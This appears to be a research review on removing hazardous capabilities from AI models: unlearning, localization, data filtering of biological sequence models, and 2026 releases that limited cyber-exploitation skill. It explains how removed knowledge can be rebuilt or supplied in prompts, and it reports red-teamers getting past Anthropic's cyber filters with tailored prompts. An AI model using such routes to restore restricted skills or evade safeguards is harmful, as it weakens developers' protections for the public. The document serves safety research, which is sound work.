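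Michaud and colleagues provide a simpler case, in which the two skills barely overlap. They trained small networks to compute parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Part of each input specified which of the remaining bits to count. A simple skill was computing the parity of three particular bits, and a composite skill was computing the parity of all nine bits from three simple skills. Each network learned two such families of skills, with no bits in common.

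The researchers then tried to keep one composite skill and remove the other. They deleted as many neurons as they could, starting with those that mattered least to the skill they wanted, while still being able to restore that skill with a little more training. Often they could restore some of the unwanted skill too. The amount depended heavily on the random seed, which determines such things as a network's starting weights. In some networks the two skills could be separated cleanly. Since the task, architecture and training procedure were the same every time, whether the skills were entangled depended largely on chance.

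Michaud and colleagues could also reduce this entanglement after training. They trained the network further on the wanted skill with a penalty known as the group lasso, which makes the quantity to be minimised:

loss on the wanted skill + λ × (sum over all neurons of ‖θ_g‖)

Here θ_g is the list of weights going into and out of neuron g, ‖θ_g‖ is its length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours using fewer neurons, because two weights of 3 and 4 add 3 + 4 = 7 to the total length if they belong to different neurons, but only √(3² + 4²) = 5 if they belong to the same one. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could no longer recover the other composite skill at any level of deletion.

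Michaud and colleagues wanted to keep one skill and could lose everything else. That is easier than removing one skill while keeping thousands of others, which is what the developer of a general model usually wants to do.

They also deleted neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise it in predicting Python code. After some further training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least important for Python. If the model had a distinct set of Python neurons, the importance estimates didn't find it. They didn't measure how much the model lost outside Python, and they acknowledge that a more sophisticated way of choosing which neurons to delete might do better.

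### Skills that build on simpler ones

Entanglement can also arise because a network needs one skill to learn another. In a larger version of the parity task, Michaud and colleagues defined four simple skills, each using a different four of the 64 available input bits, and a composite skill that used all 16. When the training data included the simple skills, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite one within two billion examples, and most of those needed no more than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite skill, none of the 40 learned it.

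The reason seems to be that a network that uses only 15 of the 16 bits does no better than guessing, because the last bit can flip the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four simple parities only has to combine four intermediate results, such as 1, 0, 0 and 1, which give a parity of 0. Networks with two hidden layers learned the composite skill faster and somewhat more often than networks with one (27 out of 40 compared with 19), as one would expect if the first layer computes the simple parities and the second combines them.

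For a developer who filters training data, it matters which skill depends on which. A network could still learn simple skills if the composite skill built on them were left out, but in practice it would not learn the composite skill without the simple ones. If exploiting software builds on finding flaws, a developer can leave out examples of exploitation and keep flaw-finding. But if a model learns to repair code partly by practising attacks on it, leaving out the attacks would also make the model worse at repair, even if a finished model could in principle repair code without them.

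Michaud and colleagues describe their task as fairly contrived and don't claim that real skills depend on each other as strongly. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The dependence also comes partly from the training method. The composite skill can be defined without the simple ones, but a network has no realistic way to learn it directly through ordinary training.

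### Facts with many connections

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* measures how closely a fact is tied to other facts, using the text that the facts come from. One map covers 1,296 people, places and other things in the Harry Potter books and links those that appear in the same chapters. A second covers US senators from 2000 to 2010 and is based on their Wikipedia articles. Each question to the model is scored by the names it contains. A name counts as 1 if it is one of the central names on the map, 0.85 if it is one link away from one, 0.72 if two links away, and so on. A question that mentions many central names scores high.

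The study tested four language models on these questions before and after unlearning. One unlearning method, WHP, retrains a model to give generic continuations instead of the facts. The other, GA+KL, uses gradient ascent on the forget set and penalises changes to the model's predictions on the retain set. The numbers below are average correlations between a question's score and the amount of correct information in the answer.

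| Stage | Correlation with correct recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 |

According to the researchers, a well-connected fact is easier to recall at first because the model has more routes to it. WHP hides the answers but leaves these routes mostly in place, so the correlation shrinks but stays positive. GA+KL changes the parameters themselves, and a well-connected fact shares its parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so its connections add to the damage. If a fact shares parameters with 20 others, one pass through the forget set updates them 21 times, compared with once for an isolated fact.

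This explanation fits what Wybitul and colleagues found, but their study doesn't test it directly, because the scores come from the text, not the networks' internals. The correlations after unlearning are also weak. One of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in recall.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers rewrote questions so that they named more or fewer people and things, then checked how recall changed:

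| Change to the question | Recall after WHP | Recall after GA+KL |
|---|---|---|
| Low score raised | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High score lowered | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

The changes go in the directions that the correlations predict, but the starting values after GA+KL don't. Before the rewriting, models recalled more on the high-scoring questions (0.37) than on the low-scoring ones (0.13), the opposite of what the negative correlation predicts. The rewriting also changed the information in the questions. One prompt said Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during a battle, and the new version named the spell, two of the friends, the place and the battle. Because the networks stayed the same throughout, the test shows that wording affects recall, but it can't show that shared parameters are the reason.

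### Knowing where knowledge is stored

If a developer knew which parameters held the restricted knowledge, it might seem that changing only those would solve the problem. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this by deciding in advance where a model would store certain facts. Each hidden unit in the relevant layers has a value vector, a fixed list of numbers that the unit adds to a word's representation when it responds. The researchers proceeded as follows:

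1. They trained a model on facts about invented authors that it was supposed to keep, letting all parameters change.
2. They taught it the facts to be forgotten while letting only a random 10% of the value vectors change.
3. They unlearned those facts by changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

They did this with four unlearning methods, two language models and five random seeds. The scores below combine forgetting and retention throughout unlearning, and higher is better. DPO is related to NPO.

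| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, true location | Llama-3.1-8B, other location | OLMo2-7B, true location | OLMo2-7B, other location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Gradient Ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Changing the true location worked no better than changing the wrong one, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues also trained the chosen value vectors so that each layer's output matched that of a model that had never learned the unwanted facts. The wrong location could reproduce those outputs about as well as the true one. A network can apparently produce the same behaviour in many ways, so a developer needn't change the same parameters that changed during learning. Lee and colleagues caution that they confined the facts artificially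 and that models trained in the ordinary way may behave differently.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, reached a similar conclusion using 36 invented facts. Their method for finding where a fact was stored scored 0.981, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the storage location was the better place to intervene for only 17 of the 36 facts. A LoRA adapter was better for 35 of the 36, so the best place hardly depended on where the fact was stored. It did depend on the unlearning method. Equally large sets of parameters selected for NPO and for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, had only about a quarter of their members in common. The researchers suggest choosing parameters by how much forgetting and collateral damage a change is likely to cause.

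Other experiments are more favourable to localization. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified hundreds of concepts that two language models encode in particular parameter vectors. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but directly erasing them removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. However, the researchers studied only concepts they could find in particular vectors, and a broad skill such as exploiting software may not be stored that way.

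In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) stored the personal details of 1,200 invented people in known parts of two language models. They divided the people into six groups, and the text about each group could change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups supplied the facts to forget and the other three the facts to keep. The researchers measured how accurately each unlearning method targeted the weights storing the facts to forget, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance. SimNPO scored only 0.515, although its answers showed nearly as much forgetting as those of OracleGrad, a method given the right weights in advance. OracleGrad scored 0.915 and did less harm to general ability.

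Boglioni and colleagues also tried to bring the details back by training the models to answer questions about other people. Models treated with OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses. SimNPO did just as well on the numerical details, and with a third method the larger model leaked no phone numbers. OracleGrad also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so its advantage may not come entirely from the location it targets. Lee and colleagues changed only the location, so their experiment is the cleaner test of whether location matters.

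The two results may be compatible. In Lee and colleagues' models, the parameters that stored the unwanted facts had already helped to store the facts to be kept. Boglioni and colleagues' models stored the facts to forget and the facts to keep, which were about different people, in separate weights, although ordinary text trained all of these weights. Knowing where knowledge is stored may therefore help mainly when little else is stored there. Boglioni and colleagues warn that ordinary models may not store memories in such limited places, and suggest that developers who train on sensitive data confine it to chosen parameters from the start.

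## Can a model rebuild removed knowledge from what it kept?

Even a removal that changes exactly the right parameters could fail if the model can reconstruct the missing knowledge. It might infer a missing fact from facts it still has, or generalize to a missing domain from related data. A user might also supply the missing information in the prompt, or let the model look it up with a tool such as web search.

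When a model uses inference or generalization to rebuild a restricted capability from material the developer wanted to keep, that is evidence that the capabilities overlap. But a capability can also return because the removal was incomplete or because someone taught it to the model again, and neither reveals much about overlap. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs a model that never trained on the restricted material, further data that doesn't contain it, and an unrestricted model for comparison.

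### Facts that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can learn a fact from training documents that contain only indirect evidence of it. They gave five well-known cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. Then they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on distances and compass directions between the renamed cities and cities that kept their real names. One training example gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km.

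The examples identify the city only when combined. A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney puts the city on a circle around Sydney. The distance to a second known city gives another circle, which crosses the first in at most two places, and a third distance usually shows which of the two is right. The researchers made this harder by adding errors to the distances and using only known cities at least 2,000 km away. Each renamed city had 5,045 examples.

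After training, the researchers asked the model which city City 50337 was. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. On average, it named the right city 56% of the time. It also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries, although no training example mentioned food.

GPT-3.5's results on four other tasks were more mixed:

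| Hidden information | Clues in the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time | single coin flips | low accuracy, but the model's probabilities pointed to the right coin in 22 of 24 training runs |
| The formulas of 19 functions | inputs and outputs | stated most of the simple formulas, struggled with more complex ones |
| Which two of five functions produced the data | inputs and outputs, with no names for the functions | poor, though better than the baseline |
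| Variables that are each 0 or 1 | whether sums of several variables were odd or even | 80% average probability for the right value |

Leftover knowledge can't explain these results, because the researchers made up the names and never stated the hidden facts in the training data. A filter that removes documents stating those facts would have kept every distance example.

But the test also made the task easier for the model in two ways. GPT-3.5 still had everything it had learned about Paris and only needed to connect a new label to it. If a filter had also removed all text about Paris, the model could at best have learned roughly where City 50337 lies. The training data also consisted of thousands of consistent clues to a handful of facts, whereas the clues in ordinary training text are scattered among irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely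 to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning.

### Deep unlearning

Because a removed fact may follow from facts that the model kept, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter standard for unlearning. Let K be the facts that a model knows, U the facts that unlearning removes, and R a set of logical rules. Ω(K ∖ U, R) is everything that the remaining facts imply under the rules. A target fact T is deeply unlearned if

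T ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

Their example is an invented family, here with two more facts added:

| Label | Fact |
|---|---|
| T | Camila's child is Wyatt (the target) |
| A | Wyatt's father is Xavier |
| B | Camila's husband is Xavier |
| C | Wyatt's mother is Camila |
| D | Xavier's wife is Camila |

Suppose C implies T, A and B together imply T (ignoring stepchildren), and D implies B. Removing only T isn't enough, because T still follows from C. If the developer removes both T and C, T still follows from A and B. The developer therefore also has to remove either A, or both B and D, because B follows from D. The two minimal sets are {T, C, A} and {T, C, B, D}, and even the smaller one includes two facts that the developer would have liked to keep.

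Wu and colleagues score a method by recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that set that the model retains. If a method removes T and A, its recall is 2/3, because it removed two of the three facts in the first set, and its accuracy is 1, because the model retains B and D. Any recall below 1 means that the target still follows from what the model kept. Here, anyone who extracts C can deduce T, so a recall of 2/3 doesn't mean that T is two-thirds safe.

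The researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, wrote 48 rules about families, and fine-tuned four language models on the facts. They then tried to remove each of 55 family facts, one at a time. The table shows the share of other facts that the models still knew once recall had reached 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
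| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Even with the best result, 0.77, removing one fact made the model lose 23% of the others, or roughly 160 out of 700. A fourth method, a version of WHP, mostly failed to reach a recall of 0.8. These scores also overstate how well the methods work, because the target may still be deducible at that recall.

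Only a small part of this damage comes from how the facts depend on each other. Some targets require removing more than ten facts, but ten facts are only 1.4% of the collection. The methods lost far more because they trained only on the target, without information about which premises to remove. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, but the researchers had to run it for longer to remove the premises too, and this erased many neighbouring facts. On the two Llama models, it kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships, which are closer to the target. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) addresses this weakness by working backwards from the target to find which premises a method has to remove.

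Deep unlearning is a property of the facts and rules, so it doesn't measure whether the model would deduce the target. A model could fail the standard and still be unable to combine A and B.

A model could also pass the test and still guess the removed fact, because much real knowledge suggests a conclusion without proving it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. These facts don't prove that Mount Fuji is a volcano, since meteorites also leave craters, but they make it a good guess, which may be enough for an attacker. The paper proposes testing unlearned models with a strong language model as the adversary.

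### Models of DNA and proteins

Developers of biological sequence models have filtered their training data for safety, which lets researchers test how far a model generalizes to material it never saw. Evo 2, which learns to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans). According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this made the model worse at predicting the sequences of human viruses and at related tasks.

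Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, looked for abilities that Evo 2 retained despite the filter. They fitted a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activations, using a small number of laboratory measurements. The fitted model predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses about as well as ESM-2, a protein model whose developers hadn't filtered out viruses. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that Evo 2 already contained relevant knowledge, though they call the correlations modest.

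The study's own control suggests that Evo 2 contained less knowledge about viruses than its score implies. Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model that hadn't trained on DNA sequences, reached about two thirds of Evo 2's score after the same procedure. Most of the score therefore doesn't depend on having learned from genomes. It may come from the laboratory measurements, which were new information about viruses. Only the remaining third is a plausible sign of generalization from the permitted genomes.

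Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained one copy of Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had withheld, and a second copy on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, which the developers had allowed. They then tested how well the models predicted a property of mutations in a virus that was not in any of their training data. The original model and the bacteriophage copy did no better than chance. The copy trained on the withheld kind of data scored about 0.6, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a specialised tool scored 0.8. Since more training on permitted viruses didn't help, the small gain came from the new data and is not evidence of overlap with what Evo 2 had learned before.

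Neither team had an Evo 2 trained on all the data, so they couldn't tell how much ability the filter had prevented. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of the ESM-2 design, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins. One test compared the models' rankings of mutations by effect with laboratory results. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The table shows how much the score rose from the smallest model to the largest.

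| Training data | Rise on viral proteins | Rise on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

Models trained without any viral proteins still improved 36% as much on viral proteins as the unfiltered models did. This is some of the best evidence that a model can rebuild removed knowledge from related knowledge, because these models had none of the removed knowledge left over and nobody had taught them any. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%, and the researchers trained each model only once.

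Generalization also depended on what the models had to predict. In the larger models, filtering harmed predictions of whether a mutated viral protein stays stable less than predictions of its fitness (how well it works). This makes sense if stability depends mostly on physics that all proteins share.

The models learned something about viral proteins from training on other proteins, but viral proteins added almost nothing to what they knew about the others. Leaving viral proteins out of training therefore did hardly any harm elsewhere. A developer who checked only for collateral damage would have called this a clean separation, even though the models still had part of the restricted capability.

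Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether permitted data could restore more of the lost ability. They took the largest model with the strictest filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins, and trained it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so when both had the extra training, the gap shrank only from about 0.116 to 0.091, roughly a fifth.

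Training on the removed viral proteins restored almost all of the lost performance with little computing. Filtering is therefore a weak safeguard when the data are public and anyone can retrain the model. But the recovery isn't evidence that the removed knowledge overlaps with what the model kept, because the retraining data contained exactly what the filter had removed.

Two results suggest that models learn little about one group of viruses from another. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some groups, the model's performance fell mostly on those groups. When Wei and colleagues trained Evo 2 on withheld data, it also improved on close relatives of the viruses in that data, but improved little or not at all on more distant ones. One viral family accounted for about three quarters of the performance that the largest filtered model lost in predicting viral sequences, so averages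 over all viruses may not apply to any particular virus.

### Knowledge supplied by the user

In *UnUnlearning* (2024), Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue that even perfectly removing knowledge from a model doesn't stop it from doing what the developer wanted to prevent. Language models can learn from their prompts, so a user can put the removed knowledge into the prompt, and the model will act as if that knowledge had never been removed. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" and conclude that developers also need to filter content.

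Suppose a model has lost all knowledge of one attack technique but still reads and writes code well. If a user pastes in a published description of the technique, the model may give working help with it, and a model with web search might find the description by itself.

The argument that a prompt can restore removed knowledge matters more for skills than for private facts. Someone who can paste a stranger's address into a prompt already knows the address. But a page of technical explanation that is useless to a novice may be enough for a model to rebuild a removed skill, if the model has kept the related skills.

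The experimental results depend on what the model has to do with the information. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt contained the relevant abstract, but this mostly required reading comprehension. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their training examples into the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on three of the five tasks, including the one about cities. Evidently, a model can't always combine the premises in its prompt. However, the researchers didn't let the model write out its reasoning, and they had chosen the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do.

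An ability that returns this way depends on newly supplied information, so its return doesn't by itself show that two capabilities overlap. The amount the user has to supply is more informative, because it measures the extra effort that the reduction argument is about.

### More capable models

Stronger models seem to be better at inferring hidden facts. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same data for four of their five tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all four. On three of these, GPT-4 was better at answering questions about the hidden information but no better at predicting further examples of the kind it had trained on, so the improvement there seems to come from inference and not just from learning the examples more accurately. Besides size, the two models may differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them, so size may not be the reason. Both models are now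 old, and their success rates are a poor guide to what current models can infer, especially since many of these write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Protein models don't reason in words, so they can only show how generalization changes with size. As they grew, the filtered models became better at viral proteins but fell further behind the unfiltered ones. Larger models learned faster from the removed proteins during retraining, but needed more of them in total because they had more to catch up on. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this contradicts a finding by Rathi and Radford on language models, so the trend may not hold for other kinds of model.

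In Wu and colleagues' family experiment, the larger models kept more of their other facts when they lost a target fact and the premises that imply it. The researchers suspect that larger models better represent how facts are connected, which would help the removal of a target spread to its premises. If so, this would also help larger models deduce the target from any premises that the removal missed.

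## What happened when developers held back hacking skill and kept coding skill?

Protein models and small language models are only a rough guide to the large systems that people use for programming. In 2026, three developers released large models whose hacking skill they had tried to limit or had not tried to build. Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed cyber-related data from part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Tencent, also a Chinese company, restricted Hy4's cybersecurity training to defensive material.

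These releases are natural experiments, meaning useful comparisons that nobody designed as research. They are imperfect because the models usually differ in size, data and amount of training, and because nearly all the figures come from the companies that made the models.

### Hacking skill without hacking lessons

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the model's cyber skill probably comes from general improvements in ability. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, a model with stronger cyber skills that isn't available to the general public. It ran these tests with its safeguards off, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what customers can get from them.

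Anthropic developed one test using programs from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it crash. The test covers about 830 entry points (places where a fuzzer can feed in data) in 228 open-source projects. The model gets an entry point but no hint about where a flaw might be. It scores 0.2 for causing a memory-related crash, and more for each further degree of control, up to 1.0 for taking over what the program does next.

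A test on the Firefox browser starts at a later stage, with the crashes already found. Anthropic gives the model 50 groups of crashes that an earlier Claude model found in version 147, all since fixed. The model must choose a promising crash and develop it into a working exploit against a copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine that lacks some of the browser's usual defences. It gets five attempts per group, 250 in all, and earns half marks for partial control.

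Anthropic also ran ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's test on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model receives the patch for each flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw unaided in this test either.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, attempts with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
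| Firefox, attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, share of graded achievements | 40% | 70% | 78% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Opus 5 crashed about as many programs as Mythos 5 but took over fewer of them. The difference was clearest on Firefox, where Mythos 5 turned 221 of its 225 at least partly successful attempts (98%) into complete exploits, compared with 131 of 218 (60%) for Opus 5 and 22 of 172 (13%) for Opus 4.8.

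Anthropic concludes from the Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not nearly as good at exploiting them. However, the Firefox test provides the crashes, so partial success there is an early stage of exploitation. OSS-Fuzz is therefore the main evidence on how well the models find flaws unaided. Both models crashed about 80% of its targets, which may be close to the maximum possible. If so, Mythos 5 could be better at finding flaws even though their scores are similar.

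The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 at exploitation also depends on the test. Opus 5 produced fewer than a third as many complete exploits as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz (4 versus 13), about three fifths as many on Firefox, and three quarters as many on ExploitBench. The OSS-Fuzz counts are so small that a few lucky attempts would change the ratio a lot.

The comparison with Opus 4.8 makes it hard to believe that flaw-finding comes with coding skill while exploitation has to be taught separately. Between the two Opus models, complete exploits rose from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench and from 22 to 131 on Firefox, while the share of OSS-Fuzz targets with a crash only doubled. If Anthropic is right that none of this came from targeted training, then exploitation also improves with general ability. It improved faster than flaw-finding did, though from a much lower starting point.

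One possible reason is that a complete exploit needs many steps that depend on each other. As with rebuilding a missing skill, small gains in reliability at each step then make the whole attempt much more likely to succeed. If so, the gap between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them may be temporary, and developers shouldn't rely on it.

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 doesn't show what deliberate training on cyber tasks adds, because the two models may differ in many other ways. A proper test would compare Opus 5 with a version that differs only in having had that training.

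### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller gap than Anthropic did. It judged that early versions of Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and to Mythos Preview, which Lee and Brumley had also tested. AISI used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through step by step to reach a goal such as stealing data.

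- **The Last Ones**, a company network: Opus 5 completed it in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to both Mythos models.
- **Doing Life**, a similar network with some basic defences: no model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than either Mythos model, but completed fewer steps on average.
- **Cooling Tower**, an industrial control system: only Mythos Preview has completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 and fewer than Mythos Preview.

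AISI's results and Anthropic's can both be right, because they measure different work. The ranges contain weaknesses that are common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. Getting through a range seems to take mostly patience, planning and keeping track of what has failed, and repairing a badly run network takes much the same abilities. Breaking a browser engine with its defences switched on is more specialised.

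Results from CyScenarioBench complicate this explanation. The security company Irregular built the benchmark to test whether models can plan and carry out multi-stage operations, which the ranges also test. Across its nine challenges, Mythos 5 had an average success rate of 47.0%, Opus 5 33.7%, Opus 4.8 24.4% and Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, 3.3%. Opus 5 was therefore well behind Mythos 5 on these challenges, although the two were level on the ranges. With only nine challenges and three ranges, neither result is strong evidence.

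### Where Anthropic's safeguards draw the line

Opus 5 developed hacking skill even though Anthropic left out cyber training, so Anthropic relies on filters to keep most customers from using that skill. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic. It passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model trained on harmful cyber exchanges, and the combined results determine whether the conversation continues.

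The filters let anyone use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, the text programmers write. They block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies often ship programs. Anthropic reasons that finding bugs in source code is a normal part of writing secure software, whereas people who search binaries are more often attackers without access to the source. It also blocks activities if it thinks the skills involved help attackers more than defenders. Its tests of the filters include attempts to exploit known flaws. Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model for general use, has nearly the same filters but also blocks searches for flaws in source code.

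This line is based on who is likely to be asking, not on a difference in skill, since a model that can read source code for a defender can read it equally well for an attacker. Attackers also have the source code of open-source software, which includes Firefox, V8 and all the OSS-Fuzz programs. The line is defensible because an attacker who gets only the location of a flaw from Opus 5 must still turn it into an exploit, or find another model to do so.

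The restriction also affects defenders. Anthropic offers exemptions to security professionals for tasks such as researching and verifying vulnerabilities, and to companies for penetration testing, in which a hired team tries to break into a system to find its weak points. An engineer without an exemption may therefore be able to find a flaw but be blocked when trying to confirm it. Because confirming a flaw is a step in both repairing and exploiting it, any restriction near that step will inconvenience someone.

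But filters, unlike skill removal, can be adjusted without retraining the model. Anthropic had a language model pick out the purely defensive conversations from a set of real security conversations with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 5's filters blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5's did. Opus 5's filters were also hard to get around. In about 100 hours of trying, the testing company Trajectory Labs completed one of the forbidden tasks, using prompts written specially for that task.

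### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the cyber data

Moonshot AI publishes its models' weights, so it can't rely on filters that a user can leave out. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October 2026, as Kimi K3 with much more training. Most of the added training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The tasks came from hundreds of fields.

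The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found it had unintentionally included cyber material and vulnerability-research tasks in both mid-training and reinforcement learning. Mid-training usually comes between the initial training on broad text and the later practice on tasks. Moonshot removed the material from both stages but kept general coding material.

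This discovery also matters for Opus 5, because a company can truthfully say that it didn't deliberately train a model on cyber tasks even if its ordinary coding data contains many of them. Some of the exploit skill that seems to come from general ability may instead come from those tasks.

To measure the effect, Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives both versions' scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, along with scores for K3 and a rival DeepSeek model. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds a score for GLM-5.3, another open-weight model.

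| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19.0% when the data was removed, but the test was probably very small. All five scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it had 21, the released model failed four and the comparison version failed two. If chance alone had divided those six failures between the two models, the split would be at least this uneven about two thirds of the time. The result is therefore compatible with no effect. It is also compatible with a larger effect than the one measured, because the version without the cuts scored close to the maximum, which left little room to measure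 any further advantage.

The improvement over K3 is much too large to be due to chance. Further training took the model from 7 tasks to 19 when the cyber data was left in, and to 17 when Moonshot removed the cyber data it found, so about five sixths of the improvement remained.

ExploitBench results show the same pattern. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a joint test of K3 by AISI and its American counterpart. K3 scored 32% and didn't take full control through any of the 41 flaws, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. A table in IT之家 lists K3.1 Pro at 74.7%. The testers may have used different settings, but that seems unlikely to explain a score more than twice as high.

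At least three things could explain why the filtered model improved so much. Practice on ordinary coding may teach skills that exploitation also needs, which would be capability overlap. The filter may have missed a good deal of cyber material. Or K3 may already have learned about exploitation in its initial training, and the extra practice made it better at using what it knew. Moonshot's cuts applied only to later stages, so they couldn't remove anything K3 had learned before. The filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford left out the restricted material from the start.

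### What the cuts cost in coding skill

K3.1 Pro is strong at coding, according to its maker, Moonshot AI. The company reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic tasks, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up from K3's 55.95%. It did less well on ProgramBench, another coding test, where it scored 31.5% compared with Opus 5.5's 65.0%.

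These figures don't show whether the cuts weakened K3.1 Pro's coding, or by how much. That would require coding scores for the version without the cuts, but the benchmark table in IT之家 compares K3.1 Pro only with other companies' models. The cuts might have had no effect on coding, or they might have lowered scores by several points, which the extra training more than made up for. The tests also measure general programming rather than the skills most at risk, which are those closest to exploitation, such as finding and patching flaws.

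Moonshot's exploit test also doesn't separate finding flaws from exploiting them. According to The Indian Express, it involves both, so the two extra failures could have happened at either step. If the cuts mainly made the model worse at finding flaws, they hurt defenders too.

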